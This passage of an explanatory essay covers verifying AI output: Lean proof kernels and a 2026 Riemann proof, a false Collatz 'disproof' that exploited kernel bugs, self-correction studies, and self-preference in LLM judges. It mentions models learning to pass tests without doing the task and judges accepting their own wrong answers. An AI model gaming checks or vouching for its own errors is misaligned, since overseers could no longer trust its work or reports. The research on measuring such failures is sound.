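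For example, an even number is twice some whole number. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even must take any two even numbers, 2j and 2k, and supply a whole number whose double is 2j + 2k. Lean accepts the proof if the author supplies j + k, with the algebra showing that 2(j + k) = 2j + 2k, and rejects it if the author supplies j × k.

Hardly anyone writes out every step at this level. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that Lean uses a large program, the elaborator, to expand the author's shortcuts into a minimal language, and a much smaller one, the kernel, to check the expanded proof step by step. A bug in the elaborator can make a correct proof fail, but an incorrect proof still has to pass the kernel to be accepted.

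The kernel receives only the steps, so its result doesn't depend on whether the author found them by insight, by trial and error or by copying a habit from training data. A biased author may keep trying the wrong approach and never find a proof, which is a failure of completeness. But the kernel rejects an invalid step no matter how many times the author submits it, so the author's bias can't make the system unsound.

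Human referees can't guarantee that a proof is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct. In 2003 Hales began a project to have a computer check the proof, and he finished it in 2014.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

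The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof on 20 November 2026, which he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional written version.

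No person had read the whole argument. A machine-written draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He said the Lean code should settle any doubt.

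A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts review. The certification applies four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the proof appeared. The formal statement must match the theorem people have in mind, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement and not a similar one, and the proof must be valid and not exploit a flaw in Lean.

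Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran some of the most detailed checks. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The proof's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so none of the library's definitions had been altered. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. If any step had been missing, Lean would have listed an extra axiom called sorryAx, named after "sorry", the word authors write in place of an unfinished proof.

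To confirm that the code proved the right statement, the community put the hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared that file with Alpöge's theorem and found the same statement in both.

Several kernels then checked the proof itself. Nanoda, written in Rust, accepted it in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. A third, lean4lean, initially reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support one construction in the proof. Sutherland recorded this separately from a rejection, a distinction many simpler checkers don't make.

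### When the checker has a bug

People use several kernels because any one of them can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because its kernel had a bug. According to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

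Nanoda didn't have the same bug, so running both kernels would normally have exposed the false proof. But according to the release notes from Lean (2026), Kumar got past both by combining the bug with an unrelated one in nanoda. Programs with different bugs protect well against accidents, because an ordinary mistake is unlikely to trigger both bugs, but less well against someone who looks for a proof that does.

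One of the two main ways to reduce this risk is to add more kernels and compare their results on the same tests. The Lean Kernel Arena does this with more than a dozen kernels, written in languages including Rust, C# and Haskell. The other way is to prove that the checker is correct. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, each come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Both accepted the Riemann proof, so the possibility of a hidden kernel bug is now very little reason to doubt it.

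### Whether the statement says what was meant

No kernel can check whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles because a false statement can be validly defined.

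*AI4SLT* (2026), which presents a Lean library for statistical learning theory, describes three cases like this from the library's development. One bound didn't follow from its assumptions, another statement failed for certain parameter values, and a third treated a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve that could rise above it. The AI reviewed all three several times without recognizing that they were false. It kept reporting unfinished proofs and proposing bigger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples.

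A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one seems more dangerous than a false one, because its proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong. *AI4SLT* calls a successful proof of a false statement the most dangerous failure, but its three cases were relatively easy to notice because a false statement has no valid proof and the AI kept getting stuck. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found weakened statements in a widely used set of formal problems. Some had an added assumption that made them easier to prove, and others covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. Models still got full credit for proving the easier versions.

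The same gap can exist between a paper and its code. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. For instance, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the file covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

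Sometimes people disagree about what the original question was. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 assumes a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians were debating whether the proof answered the original question, even though its logic was sound. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) distinguishes errors in translating a clear statement from gaps in the statement and mistakes in the source. Attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 led people to refine the original problem.

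The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement fits on one line, uses definitions already in Mathlib, and was public well before the proof, in Loeffler and Stoll (2025), *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Alpöge therefore had no opportunity to adjust it to suit his argument. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Sutherland also checked whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A subtly wrong definition would probably have caused problems in that check.

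Other statements are much harder to inspect. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable evidence, because a wrong definition would often make such a precise theorem false, but it is much weaker than the kernel's check of the proof.

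Developers can look for these errors by testing a statement on small cases, searching for counterexamples and trying to derive known consequences. They can also ask a language model to review the statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) has a language model look for one type of defect at a time and request further review when it isn't confident. The last step of a very rigorous process may therefore depend on a much less rigorous checker.

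### Type checkers, tests, solvers and lookups

Most rule-based checkers test far less than a proof checker does. A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run, and usually includes a type checker, which tests whether each operation receives the right kind of data. These tools catch misspelt names, missing arguments and attempts to add a date to a price. They don't test whether a value is right, so they would accept the charity's wrong total of £88,750 because it is a valid amount of money.

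Types can even hide a mistake. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because that type has no negatives. *AIProver* (2026) warns its model in the instructions that a statement using the wrong number type can pass the type checker and still differ in meaning from the original. To measure how much a type checker misses, a developer can make small harmful changes to working programs and count how many still compile. This gives a value of β for those changes only.

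A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It catches mistakes that a type checker can't, such as a wrong total, but only on the inputs it tries. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so even a billion tests cover almost none of them. A model may also learn to pass the tests without doing the task.

One way to measure the gap is to run a second, larger set of tests on programs that passed the first. Researchers used this method to find faulty programs that had passed HumanEval's tests. Random testing gives a more general estimate. If a program fails on a share f of inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. After 300 passes without a failure, one can be 95% confident that f is below about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The estimate holds only if the tests resemble the inputs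 the program will receive in use, and it is of little help in judging rare inputs that an attacker might choose.

A proof can cover every possible input. *Lean*, a March 2026 talk by de Moura (2026), described how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a common compression library, from C into the Lean language. The converted code passed its test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for all inputs. Someone still has to define "correct", but for a compression library that is fairly easy: decompressing a compressed file should return the original.

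Constraint solvers take a list of conditions and search for an answer that meets all of them. They can arrange a meeting around seven people's diaries, or show that no suitable time exists. They catch any breach of a listed condition, however plausible the plan looks, but miss conditions that nobody listed, such as a traveller's unwillingness to change trains at midnight. Some problems also take too long to solve, and running out of time doesn't show that no solution exists.

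Real requests are the best way to measure what a solver's rules leave out. A developer can ask users to review plans that satisfied every rule and explain why they rejected any, then count the reasons that no rule covers. When a language model translates requests into constraints, the developer also needs to compare its translations with ones that people have checked, because the solver may correctly solve a mistranslated request.

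### Precise rules with low coverage

Lookups compare a claim with a record. Software can test whether a citation's identifier leads to a real article, whether the author and date match, and whether a quoted sentence appears in the text. These checks don't establish that the article supports the claim, and a lookup can't find records missing from its database.

In a small simulation, a source checker that followed precise rules missed most of the bad citations. It gave each citation 100 points and deducted some for the source's age, the type of website, known unreliable sites and suspicious content. In the first run, all 100 citations were to genuine sources, and the checker accepted them all. In the second, about 48 were genuine and 52 were fabricated or conspiratorial. The checker rejected 19, all of them fabricated, and accepted the other 33 along with every genuine one.

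Every rejection was justified, but the checker accepted 63% of the fabricated citations (β = 63%). Fabrications made up 52% of the citations before the check and 41% of those it accepted. Judged only by its rejections, the checker would have seemed excellent. The fabricated citations were artificial and some contained obvious warning signs, so β could well be higher on realistic ones.

The checker recorded every deduction, so it was easy to find out why fabricated entries had passed. Most had lost too few points for their age or website and had triggered none of the content rules. Fabricated health claims without the usual signs of conspiracy theories often passed. The original rules assessed only what a source looked like, so looking up each source in a registry to confirm that it exists would probably catch many of these fabrications.

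A better design would also report "unresolved" when no rule applies. This would stop users from treating the absence of an objection as approval and show how many citations still needed a different check, though it wouldn't catch more fabrications.

### How much trust depends on rules

Kambhampati and colleagues accept only external verifiers as a source of guarantees, so they are sceptical of reports that models can improve essays by criticising their own drafts. There is no formal measure of whether an essay has improved. This is a good argument about guarantees, because nobody can prove that a system always gives correct answers without defining exactly what a correct answer is.

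Checkers that don't follow fixed rules can also deserve trust. Most questions people ask have no formal specification, and a charity can't wait for a formal definition of a fair summary before it publishes a briefing. Explicit rules also aren't enough to make a checker reliable, as the source checker's 63% shows. Trust should depend on a checker's two error rates, which people can also measure for a model or a human reviewer. Those rates are harder to measure for essays, because experts may disagree about an essay's quality, but experts agree on the answers to many other questions that have no formal specification.

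Formal specifications also cover a growing range of questions. De Moura recalls that proving software correct used to cost ten times as much as writing it, which limited the method to critical areas such as cryptography. AI has greatly reduced the labour. Buzzard had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and an AI did the work in 11 days. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents converted the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of checked code. Researchers in France have used formal methods to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, for which the law already sets fairly exact rules.

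Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it equally easy to decide what to prove. Axiom's classification theorem has a complete machine-checked proof, but perhaps no person has fully reviewed its thousands of lines of definitions. As AI produces more formal work, people may spend less of their time checking arguments and more of it checking whether statements mean what they should.

For ordinary work, it is practical to split the checking between fixed rules and a reviewer. Fixed rules first test the housing briefing's sums, citations and quotations. The reviewer, either a person or a language model, then has the narrower task of reading the source and judging whether a particular passage supports a particular claim.

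## Why a model overlooks its own mistakes

Having a model check its own work is the cheapest form of review, but the model often misses its own errors. This has at least three possible causes, which require different remedies.

The model may not have learned the facts that would expose the error. If nothing in its training suggests that the article cited in the housing briefing doesn't exist, rereading the briefing won't help. It needs an outside source, such as an index or a reviewer who knows the subject.

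A model may overlook mistakes in a briefing if it checks the briefing in the session that produced it. Its input there includes the request, its earlier drafts and its own confident statements, and what it writes next tends to agree with them. A new session that contains only the briefing removes this influence.

The model may also favour text like its own because it would have produced similar wording and claims. Starting a new session doesn't remove this preference, since the text is the same. A reviewer with different training may not share it, and a check done in a spreadsheet avoids it.

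### Self-correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again, with no outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

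Earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4 reached 97.5% on the maths problems, because the process could fix wrong answers and left right ones unchanged. Without it, a model that is usually right has far more right answers to ruin than wrong ones to fix. Starting at 95.5%, GPT-4 could have corrected a third of its errors and still scored lower if it had also changed 1.6% of its right answers to wrong ones.

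Some of the drop in score came from the wording of the request. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to report any serious problems with its answers, its score on 200 maths questions fell by seven, compared with one when they asked it to verify each answer and explain.

Recent results for reasoning models are better, though the gains are small. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight open reasoning models did after they first reached an answer to a maths problem. The models spent 17% to 48% of their tokens on rechecking. More than 90% of these rechecks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

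The 90% includes many cases in which the model confirmed a correct answer. It also leaves out mistakes the model fixed before reaching its first answer, which may be where much of the useful correction happens. When Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on examples with more reflection, accuracy rose by about four points, almost entirely because the first answers improved.

Explicitly asking a reasoning model to revise its answer can also help a little. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), revision raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 82.5% to 84.1% on a set of yes-or-no questions, and that of Phi-4-reasoning from 74.0% to 78.3% on questions about cause and correlation. Both gains could be due to chance. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found that reasoning models gained little from them and took much longer.

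Better models may also make errors that are harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. All three models are old, but the result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect.

### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

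A failed correction doesn't reveal whether the model lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to apply it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in two places. In one version the user's message stated that 1 + 1 = 3, and in the other the model's own reply did. Tsui then compared how often the model still reached the right answer, and defined its blind spot as

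1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of a user's message. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message, but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. These models had the knowledge to correct the errors, since they did so when the errors were in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%.

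Tsui traces the problem to training examples, most of which are polished answers that contain no corrections. Reasoning models train on text with many corrections, and their blind spot was small or even negative.

Errors that models make naturally are much harder to expose this way. When Tsui presented models with their own genuine mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They knew enough to catch at least that share, but may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

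A new session goes further than changing the apparent author, because the reviewer has none of the earlier conversation. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 programs, documents and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review with the full history and 21.7% for a second review in that same session.

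The fresh session clearly beat only the repeated review. Its lead over the single review could be chance, although it would have been statistically significant if Song had included one run whose records nobody could verify. Claude missed more than 70% of the planted errors in every condition, so the conversation was probably not the main reason it missed them. The automatic scoring may have failed to count some errors that Claude found but described in different words.

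### Accepting one's own wrong answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) measures most directly how much more readily a model accepts its own errors than other models' errors. The study gave six small open models questions about medical images from five datasets, such as where a finding lies or which disease an image shows. It collected 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions. Each model then judged all of these answers, including its own, in a new session and without being told which model wrote them. Since all the answers were wrong, every acceptance among the 122,364 verdicts was a false acceptance.

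Raw acceptance rates could mislead here. A lenient verifier accepts many of its own errors simply because it accepts many errors, and one generator's errors may convince every verifier. Jin and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic mixed-effects model, a regression that in outline has this form:

log odds of acceptance = verifier + generator + dataset + self + (question and answer effects)

The verifier term accounts for how lenient each verifier is, and the generator term accounts for how convincing each generator's errors are. The effects in brackets allow for some questions and answers being accepted more often than others. The self term applies only when the verifier is judging its own answer, and it has a separate value for each verifier. Exponentiating it gives an odds ratio, which is the factor by which the odds of accepting a wrong answer rise when the answer is the verifier's own.

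| Verifier | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 50% of comparable errors from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 | 89.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 | 84.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 | 76.0% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 | 70.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 | 69.9% |

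An odds ratio of 8.53 multiplies the odds of acceptance, not the probability. Odds are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, so a verifier that accepts half of other models' errors has odds of 1. Multiplying by 8.53 gives odds of 8.53 to 1 for its own errors, an acceptance rate of 8.53/9.53, or 89.5%. If that verifier also accepts 90% of its own right answers, its approval gives almost no information about whether one of its own answers is right.

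Because the test used a new session and no author label, neither the earlier conversation nor a stated author can be the cause. The model may still misread the image the same way twice, or favour its own kind of answer. Jin and colleagues don't claim to have identified the mechanism, but they ran two further tests that bear on it.

One test used 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the verifiers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the gap was 10.5 points, so more than half of the gap for wrong answers also appears when the model is right. The remaining 7.1 points may be specific to errors, but this remainder ranged from +26 points for Gemma to −7 for Phi, and was close to zero for MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio.

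Even the part that appears on right answers may not be a preference for familiar text. A model that solves the question again while checking tends to reach the same answer, right or wrong. The other test supports this explanation: when Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without access to their original answers, the models repeated 79.0% of the wrong answers in the same or a compatible form.

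Asking the model a narrower question worked better. In MirageCheck, the model answers again without seeing its first answer, then turns the disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. It inspects the image with both answers hidden, and a last step matches the observation to one of them. On PathVQA, one of the five datasets, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 74% to 32%. The share of right answers rejected rose from about 19% to 43%, but J, which measures how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones, still improved from 0.07 to 0.24. On MedXpert-QA, J did not improve.

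All six models were poor verifiers, wrong about half the time on average, so odds ratios this large may not hold for frontier models. As with the 2023 models, self-correction lowered their average accuracy, from 41.2% to 38.6% after five rounds of feedback from their own verdicts.

### How much self-preference is bias

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own work over other models' work. In a 2024 study of news summaries, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more strongly, which suggested that recognition might drive the preference.

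But a judge that writes better summaries than other models ought to prefer its own. Later studies therefore counted only cases in which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argued that this is still not enough, because a judge that got a question wrong may not know enough to compare the answers either, and might choose a wrong answer whichever model wrote it.

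A control for self-preference compares a judge's vote for its own wrong answer with its vote for another model's wrong answer, keeping the competing answer the same. Only the difference between the two votes counts as self-preference. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 65.4% and other models' wrong answers 42.1%, a difference of 23.3 points. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 35.5% and 35.2%.

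Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. None did on news summaries, the original test, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

A wrong answer that gets past the judge does the same harm to anyone relying on it, whatever the cause. But if the judge missed the error because it lacked knowledge, the remedy is a judge that knows more, and an equally weak judge from another developer may not help.

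Precise criteria don't remove self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on requirements that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test. They divided the rate at which each judge wrongly accepted its own outputs by the rate at which it wrongly accepted outputs from unrelated models. For code, the ratio was significantly above 1 for eight judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.8 and GPT-5 at 20. For writing instructions, it was significantly above 1 for only two. More reasoning effort did not reduce the bias on writing instructions, and a vote among several judges reduced it but did not remove it.

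GPT-5's ratio may overstate its tendency to overlook its own mistakes. The model judged 97% of the code requirements correctly, so it must rarely have passed other models' faulty code, and dividing by a very small rate gives a large ratio. Its own failures may also be subtler than other models' and so harder for any judge to catch. The medical study's regression accounts for that through its generator term, but this ratio doesn't.

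Stronger models do not seem to be fairer judges of their own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Among 20 models, the more capable ones often showed no less self-preference than the others, and sometimes showed more. Having judges compare one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. The pairing relies on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which answers are equally good, and on deliberately difficult cases they agreed with human experts about 80% of the time.

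### Labels that say who wrote a text

A judge can also be told who wrote a text, truthfully or not. Chae, Kim and colleagues tested the effect of such labels in August 2026 (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*). Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The models wrote no text, so writing style could not identify them, but their choices differed enough for a simple classifier to name the right model for 51% of the selections, compared with 10% by chance.

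The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, but much of the difference came from the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, and nearly every other judge rated them highly too. When Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and left out two judges whose scores barely varied, the average advantage fell to 0.003 points. A separate analysis of all ten judges also found no significant self-preference.

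Next, they took pairs of selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each selection either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Each one appeared under both labels, so half the labels were false. The table gives the average scores.

| True source | Label: the judge's own | Label: another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

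The label shifted scores by 0.43 points, and the true source made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as someone else's. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as someone else's.

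Whether the "own" label raises or lowers a score can depend on what the judge is scoring. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, scored out of ten, the label raised overall scores by 0.20 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Neither task has right answers, so the experiment can't show which label leads to more accurate scores. Telling a reviewer that its own work came from another model may make it stricter without helping it tell good work from bad. Leaving the label out avoids the problem but takes some care, because when an agent writes and reviews a draft in the same conversation, the conversation's format already marks the draft as its own.

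## How often different models make the same mistakes

Having a different model review the work avoids some of this favouritism, but the reviewer catches wrong answers only if the two models make different mistakes. Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models existed.

In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. Every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority output. The method was meant to make wrong results very rare, on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and a railway system around Gothenburg turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed.

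Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

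Of the 27 versions, six never failed and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

Each common fault that Knight and Leveson examined was made by students from both universities, so shared teaching did not explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means they do. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics, not the specification.

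About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. One suggested explanation is that compilers and tests catch most one-off slips, such as a mistyped variable, but miss errors caused by misconceptions that many people share. If so, the errors that remain after screening can be more correlated than the original ones.

### Why separate work produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on input x. The chance that one randomly chosen version fails is the average of θ over all inputs. For two versions, the chance that both fail on an input is θ(x)², so the overall chance of a joint failure is

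average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose that two models fail independently on each input and with the same probability, which is higher for harder inputs. The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is then the square of their average failure probability plus the variance in that probability across inputs. Multiplying the two models' average failure probabilities gives only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common than that product.

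Suppose that half of the inputs are easy and half are hard, and that each of two versions fails on 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones. Each version fails on 10% of all inputs, so if their failures were independent overall, both would fail on 1%. If their failures are independent only within each group, both fail on 0.01% of the easy inputs and 3.61% of the hard ones, or 1.8% of all inputs.

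Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own θ, and the variance becomes a covariance:

average of θ₁θ₂ = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

A covariance can be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. In the table, the first version is the same as before, and the second varies while its failure rate stays at 10%.

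| Second version | Its failures on the first half | Its failures on the second half | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same half hard | 1% | 19% | 1.81% |
| Finds all inputs equally hard | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| Finds the other half hard | 19% | 1% | 0.19% |

A checker catches more of a generator's mistakes when its biases differ from the generator's. In a hypothetical example, a generator gives 1,000 wrong answers to 10,000 questions. The checker accepts 181 of them (18.1%) if it tends to fail on the same questions as the generator, but 19 (1.9%) if it tends to fail on the others. A developer who tested the checker on wrong answers spread evenly over all the questions would measure a false acceptance rate of 10% in both cases. To get the right figure, the developer would have to test it on the generator's own mistakes.

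Finding a checker with the opposite weaknesses is much harder. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked probably wouldn't reduce correlated failures much. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), found clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single version, but no agreement on how much more.

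### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages in various combinations to produce 69 programs, and 48 passed the 200 screening tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

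Many of the joint failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought that ambiguity played no part in the students' shared faults, so the two research teams interpret the same document differently. In either case, choosing a different model, tool or language doesn't change the specification that every programmer reads.

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures.

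The average also includes the groups that never failed, about 68% of the total, so the rest must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program. When at least two programs in a group had the same fault, they outvoted the third, so voting gave no protection.

### Three measures of shared error

Two language models can both get a question wrong but give different answers. Researchers therefore use several measures of how often models make the same mistakes, and these can give different results.

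The simplest measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. If both pick wrong options at random on a question with k options, they will agree 1/(k − 1) of the time.

The phi correlation ignores which wrong answer each model gives and measures whether they fail on the same questions. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and b is the share of questions that both get wrong, then

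φ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions.

The third measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It measures how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

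CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two models would agree if they kept their accuracies but erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so an answer that barely beats the others counts differently from one with a probability close to 1.

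The table applies all three to two models that answer 100 questions with five options each. Each model gets 20 wrong. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ¼ = 0.65. The last column assumes the second model checks the first by answering each question itself and accepting any answer that matches its own.

| Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both wrong | φ | CAPA | Wrong answers accepted (β) |
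|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 | 0.09 | 20% |
| 12 | 3 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 15% |
| 12 | 12 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 60% |

In the third row, for example, both models are right on 72 questions and give the same wrong answer on 3. Observed agreement is 0.75, and CAPA is 0.10/0.35, or 0.29.

None of the three measures gives β directly. In the second and fourth rows, the models always agree when both are wrong, but the checker accepts three times as many wrong answers in the fourth row because the models are wrong together more often. CAPA ranks the second and third rows in the opposite order from β. A high figure on any of these measures is a warning sign, but someone choosing a checker still has to count the wrong answers it accepts.

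### What the large comparisons found

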